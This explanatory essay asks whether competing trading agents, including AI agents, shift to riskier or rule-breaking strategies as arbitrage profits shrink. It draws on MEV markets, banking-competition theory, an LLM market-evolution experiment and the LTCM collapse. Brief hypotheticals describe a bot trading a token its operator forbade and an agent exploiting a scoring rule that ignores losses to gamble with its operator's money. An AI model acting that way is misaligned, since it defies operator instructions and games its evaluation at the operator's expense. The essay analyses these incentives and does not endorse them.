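# Do Competing AI Agents Turn to Riskier Strategies When Easy Profits Run Out?

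## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or an equivalent, where it is more expensive, to lock in the difference. Suppose an asset sells for 100 on one exchange and 101 on another. A trading program, or bot, that buys on the first and sells on the second at the same moment gains 1, minus its costs, whatever happens to the asset's price afterwards. Other bots can find the same opportunity.

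As they arrive, their trading closes the gap. Their purchases raise the price on the cheaper exchange and their sales lower it on the more expensive one, until the prices are, say, 100.45 and 100.55. If the round trip costs 0.10, no profit is left.

The gain can also vanish while the gap stays at 1. Often only the first bot to arrive can make the trade, so the bots compete to be first by buying faster equipment or paying whoever decides the order of trades. A bid of 0.50 for priority loses to 0.60, which loses to 0.70, and the winner may keep very little. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) describes such bidding on the Ethereum blockchain. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. When many bots on Ethereum spot similar opportunities, most of the value goes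 to the validator, the operator who proposes the block.

The same thing has happened in stock markets, where firms compete on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises a study by economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim of two securities that both track the S&P 500 share index. The median arbitrage opportunity between them lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. The profit on each opportunity stayed constant, but firms had to be faster to get any of it.

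Suppose a prize *V* goes to one of *n* equally good bots, each of which spends *K* on its attempt. Each bot's expected profit is then *V*/*n* − *K*. This is positive as long as *n* is smaller than *V*/*K*, so new bots keep arriving until *n* reaches *V*/*K*. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.05, that happens at 20 bots, which together spend 1 to win 1. Wu and Öz (2026) use a fuller version of this condition in *To Wait or To Probe* to model arbitrage bots on Base, a fast, low-fee blockchain built on Ethereum.

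The drift claim is that competing agents move to riskier strategies because safe profits have run out. It has some urgency now that AI agents have begun to trade. An AI agent is a program built on a learned model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction. Much of the evidence, however, comes from arbitrage bots, many of which follow rules that a person wrote, and from hedge funds, which people still run. Both face the same shrinking profits and have longer records than AI agents.

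### Arbitrage, bets, manipulation and rule-breaking

Real arbitrage is seldom as clean as the example, because it usually takes capital and the two halves of the trade rarely happen at the same instant. A bot that buys at 100 and needs a minute to sell at 101 carries inventory risk, the risk that the asset loses value before the bot can sell or hedge it. If the bot instead buys at 100 with no sale lined up, because its model predicts 105 tomorrow, it has made a directional bet, a position that gains only if the price moves one way. There is a gradual range between the two, so some real trades are hard to classify, but the distinction is standard. In its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission listed arbitrage and directional trading as separate strategies of high-frequency traders, the firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second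 and hold positions briefly.

Manipulation is creating a false price or a false impression in order to profit from others' reactions. A bot might place large buy orders on the higher-priced exchange, wait until other traders read them as demand and push the price to 103, then sell and cancel the orders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) covers orders that give "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level, and it lists algorithmic and high-frequency strategies among the means. Whether such orders count as manipulation under the regulation depends mainly on their actual or likely effect. In American commodity markets, courts have long required proof that the trader specifically intended to create the artificial price, which is hard to prove when the trader is a program.

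Rule-breaking means profiting by violating a law, a contract, a platform's rules or an operator's instructions. It overlaps with manipulation, because much manipulation is illegal. But a bot can exceed a position limit without deceiving anyone, and it can bluff its rivals in a game that allows bluffing.

### Three meanings of "riskier"

The entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five widely used technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. For competing agents, it helps to distinguish three ways a strategy can be riskier: the agent's own results may vary more, the agent may be more likely to be punished, or other people may lose more.

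A strategy can be riskier in the sense that its results are more spread out. The arbitrage bot earns 1 on every 100. Another bot buys an asset at 100 and holds it overnight, after which the price is 110 or 92 with equal chance. This bot also earns 1 on average, but each result is 9 away from that average. If the bet is lawful and the bot's owner stakes only spare money, nobody else is worse off and there is nothing to punish.

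Now suppose an operator has told a bot not to trade a certain token, and the bot finds the old gap of 100 and 101 in that token and takes it. The trading gain is as certain as before, and the buyer and the seller both get prices they accepted. What has grown is the chance that the operator shuts the bot down. (One could count a shutdown as one more outcome and say that the spread has widened too. It is clearer to measure the spread before penalties.)

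Harm to others can grow without either of these. Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a security at 100 when the price of a closely related security jumps, and a faster firm buys at 100 before the dealer can withdraw the offer. The faster firm takes little price risk and need not break any rule. Dealers recover the loss by quoting worse prices to everyone. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that these races act like a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or $50 per million dollars traded. The average race is worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move), but the total at stake is about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

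So wider swings in a fund's returns are no evidence of misconduct, and a clean legal record does not make a strategy harmless.

### What an agent can do when a safe profit disappears

An agent can simply live with the smaller gain. If it does not, it has at least nine other options, and most of them involve no gamble:

| Response | In the example of 100 and 101 | What becomes riskier |
|---|---|---|
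| Quit | Stop trading and use the capital elsewhere | Nothing |
| Cut costs | Spend less on each attempt, so that a gain of 0.10 still pays | Nothing |
| Merge | Join a rival, or a firm that controls priority | Others may lose from weaker competition |
| Collude | Hold bids for priority down while rivals do the same | Others lose; an explicit agreement also invites punishment |
| Add leverage | Make the same trade with borrowed money | The agent's results, and the lender's |
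| Take price risk | Hold the asset in the hope of a rise | The agent's results |
| Manipulate | Create a false price and trade against it | Punishment and harm to others |
| Break rules | Trade where a law, contract or instruction forbids it | Punishment, and often harm to others |
| Find a new safe profit | Look for a gap that rivals have not yet noticed | Nothing |

Leverage is easy to overlook because the trade itself stays the same. Suppose the gain on every 100 traded has fallen from 1 to 0.10. A bot with 100 of its own can borrow 900, trade 1,000 and earn 1 again, before interest. But if the two prices move apart by 2% instead of converging, and the bot has to close its position, it loses 20, a fifth of its capital. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high or trade less aggressively without an explicit agreement, which makes their profit safer at someone else's expense. This is a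 response to competition, and possibly a harmful one, but it lowers the rivals' risk, contrary to the drift claim.

Bots do look for new safe profits in practice. In September 2025, two newly launched tokens attracted many bots to Base. Wu and Öz counted 504 bots of one type active over four weeks, and 412 of them traded the new tokens. Most of the 504 bots (464) appeared in those weeks and never again.

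### Adaptation and selection

A market can become riskier even if no agent changes its strategy. Suppose a market has 80 cautious bots and 20 gamblers. If the safe profit disappears and 60 of the cautious bots quit, gamblers go from a fifth of the market to half, though each still trades as it did before. This is called selection, where the mix of strategies changes because some agents leave and others enter or grow. It differs from adaptation, in which an agent changes its own strategy.

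Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, illustrated the distinction with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. If the petrol is moved to another road, some stranded travellers set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes though no traveller has changed course. An observer might think that the survivors had adapted to their surroundings, when the surroundings had "adopted" them. Alchian also argued that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful. Studying only the surviving traders will therefore tend to make boldness seem wiser than it was.

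Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, an experiment in which populations of 20 language-model agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

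Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. At the start of the second market, the average agent wrote 309 tokens for a payment of 100, a loss of 209 a round, which bankrupts it in its fifth round. Prompts that told the agent to skip its working survived longer, and accuracy fell as the working disappeared. That market had no fine for wrong answers. The agents did not trade with one another and no safe profit ran out, so the experiment does not test the drift claim. It does show that competition can transform a population's behavior without any agent responding to an incentive.

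Real markets mix the two processes. In July 2025 Base began to order transactions in slices of 200 milliseconds inside its two-second blocks. The change hurt probing bots, which send streams of heavy transactions that look for a profitable route as they execute, and favoured bots that work out the trade beforehand. Comparing the four weeks before with the four weeks after, Wu and Öz found that 741 probing bots had vanished, 120 new ones had appeared and 37 had stayed. The 37 did adapt: the median number of times they checked the state of the market before a trade fell from 39 to 12. Yet across all types, 167 of the 174 bots active in both periods kept the type they had. Selection did most of the work. (The trigger was a new protocol and not crowding, and the survivors became leaner, not bolder, so Base is a lesson in method more than evidence of drift.)

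How to prevent the risky behaviour depends on whether it comes from adaptation or selection. If agents adapt, an operator can test how an agent behaves when its profits fall, forbid the worst strategies and watch for a change after a run of losses. If selection is at work, every agent may pass that test and never change, while the reckless ones become a larger share of the market. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the whole. Prevention then has to address who enters, who gets more capital and what the market pays for. People can also do the selecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a selection pressure when developers and users replace agents according to their performance. A firm can therefore start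 taking more risk by replacing a cautious bot with a bold one, even if neither bot changes its behaviour.

### How to test the claim on a real case

The most basic question about any supposed case of drift is whether profits, after bids, equipment and fees, fell first. Profit per opportunity alone can mislead, since it did not decline in trading between Budish, Cramton and Shim's two securities. The dates also need checking. The number of probing bots active on Base each week had already fallen from 309 to 125 in the three weeks before the protocol change of July 2025, so the new protocol cannot explain that part of the fall. Wu and Öz think it probably happened because a boom in AI-themed tokens was ending.

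Finding out whether the same agents changed requires records that follow one trader through time, and these are scarce. Blockchain data track addresses, and one operator can run many. Wu and Öz suspect that a bot that truly changes its method is likely to reappear as a new contract with a new identity. If so, some of the apparent selection on Base is operators adapting.

A comparison group helps rule out causes other than competition. Ideally, it consists of similar agents, over the same period, whose safe profits held up. If they also took more risk, a volatile year or cheap credit is a better explanation than competition. Few studies of real markets have a comparison as good as the one Pilgrim and colleagues made, by running a neutral version of their experiment in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy in that version still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was too uneven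 across the ten runs to be statistically significant, but rewording the prompts may have produced some of the rise to 94% on its own.

It also matters whether the risky strategy was already in use when profits were high. If a firm manipulated prices in its best year, a later fall in profits can't explain why it started. Some strategies also spread simply because they have become possible. For example, Ethereum bots have moved from trades that complete within a single block towards trades that span several blockchains and exchanges. Sarenche and Liu attribute the move to the growth of new networks on top of Ethereum and to frictions between markets, which created opportunities that had not existed before. Without that explanation, the move could look like a response to exhausted profits.

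## Why shrinking profits might push an agent towards risk, and why they might not

Economists developed the main argument for drift towards risk while studying banks. American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance had always given banks a reason to take risks, because a bank kept the profits if a risky loan paid off, the insurer repaid depositors if the bank failed, and premiums did not rise with the risk. Economists therefore had to explain why the trouble took so long to arrive.

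Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether weak competition had kept banks careful. A banking licence was valuable when a bank had few rivals, and a bank that failed lost its licence. As competition grew, licences lost value, and banks bought riskier assets and held less capital of their own. Keeley's 1988 working paper used data on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986.

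### The value of staying in business

Franchise value is the present value of the future profits an agent loses if it fails or is shut down. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) worked out how large franchise value must be to keep a bank from gambling. Their reasoning applies to any agent that can lose its place in a market.

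Suppose an agent earns the same safe profit every period. A unit of profit next period is worth *d* today, where the discount factor *d* is below 1. The stream of safe profits is then worth *V* = safe profit / (1 − *d*).

Now the agent finds a gamble that adds *g* to its expected profit this period, but it survives the gamble only with probability *s*. If it declines, it gets the safe profit plus a future worth *d* × *V*. If it gambles once and then returns to safe trading, it gets the safe profit plus *g*, plus a future worth only *s* × *d* × *V*. Declining is at least as good when

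*g* ≤ (1 − *s*) × *d* × *V*.

The right-hand side is the chance of failure multiplied by what the agent loses if it fails. The gamble may be a directional bet that could wipe the agent out, or it may be a breach of the rules, in which case *s* is the chance of not getting caught.

Take *d* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8:

| Safe profit | *V* | Limit on *g* | Extra gain on offer | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
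| 10 | 100 | 18 | 5 | Declines |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 3 | Gambles |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 | Declines |

Between the first and second rows, competition cuts the safe profit by 90% but the gamble's extra gain by only 40%, and the agent switches to the gamble. In the third row the safe profit is as low as in the second, but competition has cut the extra gain by 80%, and the agent stays prudent. With these values of *d* and *s*, the limit is always 1.8 times the safe profit, so the agent's choice stays the same if rivals halve both the safe profit and the extra gain. Drift therefore requires the risky profit to erode more slowly than the safe one. The drift argument usually depends on this assumption, which may be false because rivals can crowd into a popular bet as easily as into a popular arbitrage.

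The formula also implies that some agents will gamble even if profits haven't fallen. An impatient agent with *d* = 0.5 and a safe profit of 10 has a limit of 2, so it accepts the gamble worth 5. A patient agent also accepts it if the gamble fails only once in a hundred tries, because its limit is then 0.9.

When banks compete for deposits by offering more interest, the profit from risky lending falls less than the profit from safe lending, because a gambling bank pays the interest only if its gamble succeeds. Suppose a bank lends out 100 of deposits. Safe loans return 110. Risky loans return 115 with probability 0.8 and 60 otherwise, which averages 104, so they are the worse investment. If the bank owes its depositors 102, safe lending earns 8. Risky lending earns 13 four times in five and nothing when it fails, because the deposit insurer covers the shortfall, so it averages 10.4. The extra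 2.4 is far below the limit of 14.4.

Competition then raises the amount owed to 109. Safe lending now earns 1 and risky lending earns 4.8. The extra gain from gambling has risen to 3.8 while the limit has fallen to 1.8, so the bank gambles.

In the model of Hellmann and colleagues, strong enough competition makes every bank gamble. The banks then bid deposit rates up further, which shrinks the profit from gambling too. But no bank can return to safe lending alone, because at those rates safe loans would barely make money or would lose it. This result is less hopeful than the last row of the table, because it shows that competition can eliminate the risky profit too and still leave everyone gambling, if it raises a cost that only survivors pay.

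Hellmann and colleagues found that making bank owners stake more of their own money, an obvious remedy for excessive risk-taking, can increase it instead. Capital is expensive, so a bank that must hold more of it earns less in every future period and has a smaller franchise to protect. For banks that are patient enough, this effect outweighs the benefit of having more to lose today. They favoured a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects future profits directly.

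### The dispute over banks

Regulators still use the argument. The ECB (2025) describes the value of a bank's deposit business as an asset that banks aim to protect, which may reduce their incentive to take risks. But economists have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether competition makes banks riskier.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and the theory fragile. The standard models looked at how banks compete for deposits. Banks also compete for borrowers, which lowers the interest borrowers pay and can make them more careful. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between a project that returns 112 for certain and one that returns 118 half the time and otherwise nothing. If it owes 110, the safe project leaves it 2 and the risky one 4 on average, because it defaults when the project fails.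 If it owes 105, the safe project leaves it 7 and the risky one 6.5. The lower interest gives the firm a reason to choose the safe project, so the bank's loans are safer, although it earns less on each.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) that competition can make bank failures either more or less likely. Lower loan rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce the interest a bank collects from borrowers who repay, which covers its losses on those who don't. When a second or third bank enters a monopolist's market, the benefit of safer borrowers can outweigh the lost interest, making failures less likely. In a market that is already crowded, the lost interest matters more and further entry makes failures more likely, so the relation between competition and failure can be U-shaped.

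Only part of this seems to carry over to trading. An arbitrage bot can also face thin margins, but it has no borrowers who behave better when it earns less, so the half of the U where competition lowers risk has no obvious counterpart.

The argument that competition reduces risk depends on competition making loans cheaper, which may not happen even among banks. Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026) explain that more banks can make loans more expensive because each bank worries more that an applicant has already been turned away elsewhere. According to *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, the McCombs School of Business' account of their findings, one additional bank in a market was associated with 14% more lending and a rise of 1.1 basis points in the probability of default, or about one extra default in 9,000 loans. The rise in risk contradicts Boyd and de Nicoló, but it is tiny.

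Pooled studies show a similar result. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that competition had an economically negligible effect on stability, though the results depended systematically on how researchers defined the two terms. In *Another Look at 'Bank Competition and Financial Stability'*, Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020) redid the analysis, added 35 studies, and confirmed that the effect is negligible.

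Two studies with unusually good comparison groups suggest that the average is near zero because competition has different effects in different places, not because it has no effect.

In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) studied what happened when American states opened their banking markets to out-of-state banks in the 1980s and 1990s. States opened to one another at different times, and nearby banks were affected more. When California let in banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks in northern California because they were closer. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare banks within the same state and year, and follow each of 446 holding companies as the competition it faced changed. By their estimate, going from low competition (the 25th percentile) to high (the 75th) raised both the volatility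 of a company's share price and its average loss on the worst days by about 50%. Profits and franchise values fell, while the companies lent more to new customers and earned more of their income outside lending.

This is close to what the drift claim predicts, because profits fell and the same companies changed what they did. But the evidence is open to dispute, since an earlier study of the same wave of deregulation, by Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan, found that bad loans declined. Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen (2019) also found that squeezed banks took more risk, but other banks became more likely to buy them, so risk-taking was not the only response.

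The other study, *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022), covers nineteenth-century American banks, which had neither deposit insurance nor a central bank. Founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people took twice as much capital as in a smaller town, so a census could suddenly make entry harder in one town than in a nearly identical one. Existing banks were exempt from the requirement, so any difference in how they behaved must have come from the threat of new rivals. Lending grew about 20 percentage points less over ten years in towns where the 1880 census had raised the capital requirement, according to *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019). Banks in the towns that were easier to enter were also more likely to fail in a crisis. The effect evidently does not depend on government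 insurance, though these banks could still leave losses with their depositors.

The most direct challenge to Keeley's argument comes from *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025). Among American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, a higher franchise value predicted less capital and a higher risk of insolvency, the opposite of what Keeley's argument implies. This may be partly because, as De Nicolò also found, franchise value rises with the benefit a bank draws from government guarantees, and a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to fear failure. The incentive in the formula was still present in the theoretical models that De Nicolò examined, but banks in those models were not always safer once everything else had adjusted.

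The sudden threat of new competitors, which is the case most like a crowded arbitrage, has probably pushed some banks towards risk, but that doesn't mean rich agents are safe.

### Agents close to failure

The formula treats failure as something that only the gamble can cause. An agent may also fail because its safe profit no longer covers its bills. Suppose a trading firm must pay 5 this month for data and servers or close, and it has no savings. If safe trading earns 3, the firm closes for certain. A trade that gains 10 or loses 10 with equal chance earns nothing on average, but it keeps the firm alive half the time. If the trade fails, creditors absorb the loss, because limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they put in. Economists call this gambling on resurrection, and Hellmann and colleagues cite work documenting it among failing banks. (Their own model excludes it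 by assuming that a regulator closes every insolvent bank at the end of each period.)

The same threshold can make an agent more careful. When the firm's safe trading earned 10, it had 5 left after paying its bills, so it could afford a side bet that might gain or lose 4. When the safe profit falls to 6, only 1 is left, and the same bet would close the firm half the time. A firm that wants to survive gives up the bet. So as its profits fall, the firm first becomes more cautious, and it turns to desperate gambles only when safe trading can no longer cover its bills.

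*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* models the cautious phase. In that model, banks with thinner margins may respond to the threat of failure by choosing safer loans. They still fail more often, because the safer loans don't make up for the lost margin. A rise in failures is therefore weak evidence that agents have chosen riskier strategies. Some of the nineteenth-century banks in contested towns, for example, may have failed simply because they earned less.

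### Competing for rank

Some agents take risks because of their rank, regardless of how much they earn. Mutual funds at the top of the annual rankings attract a disproportionate share of new money. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that this gives a manager who is behind at mid-year a reason to take more risk. Suppose the leader is 5 percentage points ahead and finishing last is little worse than finishing in the middle. If the trailing manager holds the same shares as the leader, the gap stays at 5 points. But a bet with equal odds of gaining or losing 10 points relative to the leader gives the manager an even chance of finishing first.

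In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. They found that funds that were losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility in the later months by more than funds that were winning.

Later research has been divided because competition gives managers conflicting motives. A leading manager who expects rivals to gamble may take more risk too, or may copy their bets to protect the lead. A trailing manager who fears dismissal may hold what everyone else holds, since bosses forgive a loss that others shared more readily than one from an unusual bet. Which motive is stronger depends on how steeply rewards rise for top performers and how harshly poor performers are punished.

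Ranking also makes the drift claim harder to test, because half of all funds are below the median every year, even when all of them make money. If the lower half take more risk in a year like that, the cause is rivalry rather than a loss of safe profits.

### When the honest competitor cannot afford to stay honest

Andrei Shleifer's 2004 article *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* examines conduct that is wrong but saves money, such as employing children, paying bribes or manipulating reported earnings. Shleifer argued that competition alone can lead to such conduct, which people tend to blame on greed. If one firm lowers its costs by behaving badly, it can lower its prices, and its rivals must then do the same, accept a loss or leave the market.

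The argument fits bidding among arbitrage bots well. Suppose an arbitrage is worth 1 and a legally required check on the counterparty costs 0.20. A bot that makes the check can bid at most 0.80 for priority, so a bot that skips it can win every time by bidding 0.81. If all the bots skip the check, they bid one another up to 1, and none of them profits from breaking the law. The money saved by skipping the check goes to whoever sells priority. This outcome doesn't require a preference for risk, and if nobody enforces the law, skipping the check carries almost no risk.

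Enforcement can remove the advantage of skipping the check. A 3% chance of a fine of 10 costs 0.30 on average, which is more than the check costs, so the honest bot can again outbid the others. This only works if the operator cannot avoid the fine by disappearing. Customers can have the same effect if they notice bad conduct and pay more to avoid it.

Shleifer qualified his argument by noting that, in the long run, competition makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and for governments that enforce it. It is reasonable to hope that this will reduce child labour over several generations, but the effect is too slow to help much in a market where bidding takes milliseconds.

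Shleifer's mechanism also differs from drift in its timing. The first firm may cheat while profits are still high, because cheating pays. The cheating then lowers profits, which forces the other firms to choose whether to cheat too. Data showing only that thin profits and widespread rule-breaking occur together could not distinguish the two explanations.

### Which assumptions fit software agents

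Unlike a bank, which has a licence, shareholders and a long future, a trading program may have no wealth of its own and no incentive to avoid being shut down. Its operator usually bears the losses. How well the banking argument applies to AI agents therefore depends on who decides how much risk to take and what that party can lose.

In the banking example, the risky loans returned 104 on average, while the safe ones returned 110. The risky loans attracted the bank only because someone else paid when they failed. An operator that chooses the strategy and trades with its own money bears the whole loss, so it has no reason to choose such loans, however thin the safe profit becomes. It might still take a risky trade that pays better on average, but that is ordinary investment. An operator that trades with borrowed money, as many hedge funds do, is partly in the bank's position.

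Closure also does less harm to a bot's operator than to a bank, because the operator may be able to relaunch the same code under a new identity after an exchange bans it. Suppose a relaunch costs 5. With the earlier values of *d* and *s*, the limit on the gamble's extra gain is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 5, or 0.9, whether the safe profit is 10 or 1. The operator therefore accepts the gamble worth 5 when business is good and the gamble worth 3 when it is bad. Having so little to lose leads the operator to take risks at all times, so it does not predict *drift*. For the same reason, a penalty works better if it falls on an operator that regulators can identify than on an address the operator can abandon.

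The incentives change when the agent itself picks the strategy. Suppose an operator scores an agent on its gains, and resets its account to the starting balance after a large loss without counting the loss against it. An agent that maximises its score will then gamble with the operator's money for the same reason that the insured bank gambled with the insurer's. The scoring period also matters, because an agent that maximises profit over a single day gives no weight to the business it might lose tomorrow. This amounts to setting *d* to zero.

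All this assumes that the agent compares present gains with future losses, and many programs don't. A rule-based bot follows its rule until someone rewrites it. A learning algorithm may learn to avoid a risky option after a few early losses, even if that option has a higher average return. A language model told that it will go bankrupt may respond more to the wording of the instruction than to any estimate of *V*. Selection can still change a population of such programs, as it did in the arithmetic markets described earlier.

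Ranking probably applies to AI agents more easily than franchise value does, because it doesn't require the agent to look ahead. Suppose an operator runs ten bots and each month copies the one that earned the most. Eight earn 1 every month. The other two place independent bets that gain 10 or lose 8 with equal chance, which also averages 1. In three months out of four, at least one of those two wins its bet and earns the most. The operator copies it and ends up with a riskier set of bots that earns no more on average, even if the safe profit never shrank.

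## Hedge funds whose arbitrage became crowded, 1994 to 2007

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. They can borrow far more than mutual funds can, and some make most of their money from arbitrage. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998 and the sudden losses of computer-driven share-trading funds in August 2007 both come close to fitting the drift claim.

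### A convergence trade, step by step

The US Treasury regularly issues new 30-year bonds. The newest one is the easiest to buy and sell, so traders pay slightly more for it than for a bond a few months older, although the same government promises nearly the same payments on both. Suppose the newer bond costs 100 and the older one 99.50. A fund can try to earn the difference in four steps:

1. It borrows the newer bond from someone who owns it and sells it for 100.
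2. It buys the older bond for 99.50, mostly with borrowed money, and gives the lender the bond as collateral.
3. It waits. Once the Treasury issues another bond, the "newer" one is no longer the newest and tends to lose its premium.
4. When the two prices meet, it sells the older bond, buys back the newer one and returns it to its owner.

If both bonds are then at 98, the fund has made 2 on the bond it sold and lost 1.50 on the bond it bought. If both are at 103, it has lost 3 on the bond it sold and made 3.50 on the one it bought. Either way it gains 0.50, minus costs.

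Traders call this a convergence trade. After LTCM nearly collapsed, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a US government panel of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main market regulators, examined such trades in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). The panel noted that some of these trades offer a reason to think the prices must meet, while others are "more purely speculative". Even in the Treasury trade, the gap can widen before it closes. If it goes from 0.50 to 1.50, the fund has lost 1 on paper, and its lenders will want more collateral that day.

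A gain of 0.50 on 100 is small, so the fund needs leverage, here the ratio of its positions to its own capital. Ignoring costs, its return is the leverage multiplied by the gain on each unit traded. To earn 20% a year from gaps worth 1%, it needs positions of 20 times its capital. If competition halves the gaps to 0.5%, it needs 40 times. If the gaps then widen by one percentage point, it loses 40% of its capital instead of 20%. A widening of 2.5 points wipes it out, whereas before it could have survived almost 5. If the fund had kept its positions at 20 times its capital, it would have earned 10% and taken no extra risk.

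### Long-Term Capital Management

John Meriwether, a former head of bond arbitrage at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded LTCM with a group that included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund looked for small pricing anomalies and tried to insulate itself from overall market movements, according to the London Review of Books' *Fear in the Markets*. About 80% of its balance-sheet positions were in rich countries' government bonds.

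Long-Term Capital Management did extremely well at first. Its returns after fees were 19.9% for the last ten months of 1994, 42.8% in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. It made only 11.1% in the first eight months of 1997 and slightly less than 20% for the whole year.

Imitation probably explains part of the decline. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed traders for *Arbitrage*, a chapter on the fund, argues that LTCM's success led many others to copy its trades, which would have narrowed the gaps. But LTCM had also grown large enough to use up its own opportunities. Its capital was $6.7 billion in September 1997, and in a few futures markets it held well over 10% of all outstanding contracts.

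At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36% to $4.8 billion. The fund apparently kept its positions as large as before, so returning the money raised its leverage rather than reducing its exposure to crowded trades. Its assets were $129 billion, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets put its leverage at 28 to 1. With the returned money still in the fund, the ratio would have been about 17 to 1. If the assets earned 1% more than they cost to finance, the fund would have made about 17% a year on the larger capital and 27% on the smaller.

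LTCM looks like a case of adaptation, because the same people took more risk with the same fund after profits fell. But there are good reasons to doubt that thin profits were the main cause. Heavy borrowing was LTCM's business model from early on, so it can't have been a last resort. In its best years, the fund already held close to $100 billion of positions with less capital than it had in 1997.

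Fees also gave managers a reason to borrow in good years and bad. A typical hedge fund manager received 20% of the gains above a benchmark but did not have to pay back 20% of the losses. Suppose a fund of 100 can either gain 10 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 30. The safe choice pays the manager 2. The gamble pays the manager 6 half the time, or 3 on average, while investors break even on average before fees and lose 3 after them. LTCM's partners had their own money in the fund and a valuable franchise to protect, which should have made them more careful. They don't seem to have thought they were gambling. The firm maintained that its portfolio was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500.

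Credit was also unusually easy to get. Before 1998, banks and securities firms loosened their collateral terms to compete for hedge funds' business, and nobody outside LTCM effectively limited its total borrowing. Competition therefore contributed to the risk partly through rivalry among lenders. LTCM's leverage was extreme for a hedge fund, since most others that reported to regulators were below 2 to 1, but it was ordinary for Wall Street, where the five largest American investment banks averaged 27 to 1 at the end of 1998.

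LTCM also went into other kinds of trade, and the drift claim is stronger for these. One was merger arbitrage, also called risk arbitrage. Suppose a company offers 50 a share for a rival whose shares trade at 47. A fund that buys at 47 gains 3 if the merger goes through, but loses 12 if the merger collapses and the shares fall back to 35. Such trades make money on average only if more than four in five of the mergers succeed. No second asset guarantees the price of 50, so the fund is betting on how lawyers, regulators and boards will act.

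Another was selling equity volatility. The fund sold options, which work like insurance against large movements in share prices, and traded shares to offset most of its exposure to their direction. It made money if share prices moved less than the option prices implied and lost money if they moved more. Histories of the fund usually date its large positions in mergers and volatility to 1997 and early 1998, after bond trades had become less profitable. That timing fits a drift toward riskier strategies, although a firm with so many option theorists might have sold options anyway. By the definitions used so far, the merger and volatility trades are both closer to bets than to arbitrage, though neither is simply a bet that the market will rise.

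The Working Group worried that regulators could cause this kind of shift by requiring funds to hold more capital, because managers who still had to meet the same target return might move into more speculative trades. Leverage and new trades can partly replace each other, so a rule that limits only borrowing may change the form of the risk.

On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors sold assets that were risky or hard to trade and bought safe ones, and price gaps widened in many markets at once. LTCM had spread its money across countries, but nearly all of its trades relied on such gaps narrowing. It lost $1.8 billion in August alone, which left it with $2.3 billion. In Risk of Ruin's podcast *Inside Long Term Capital*, the LTCM partner Eric Rosenfeld recalled that the end came when the firm's main broker was about to cut off its access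 to its cash. Without that access, the fund could not have met its lenders' demands for collateral. In late September, 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund.

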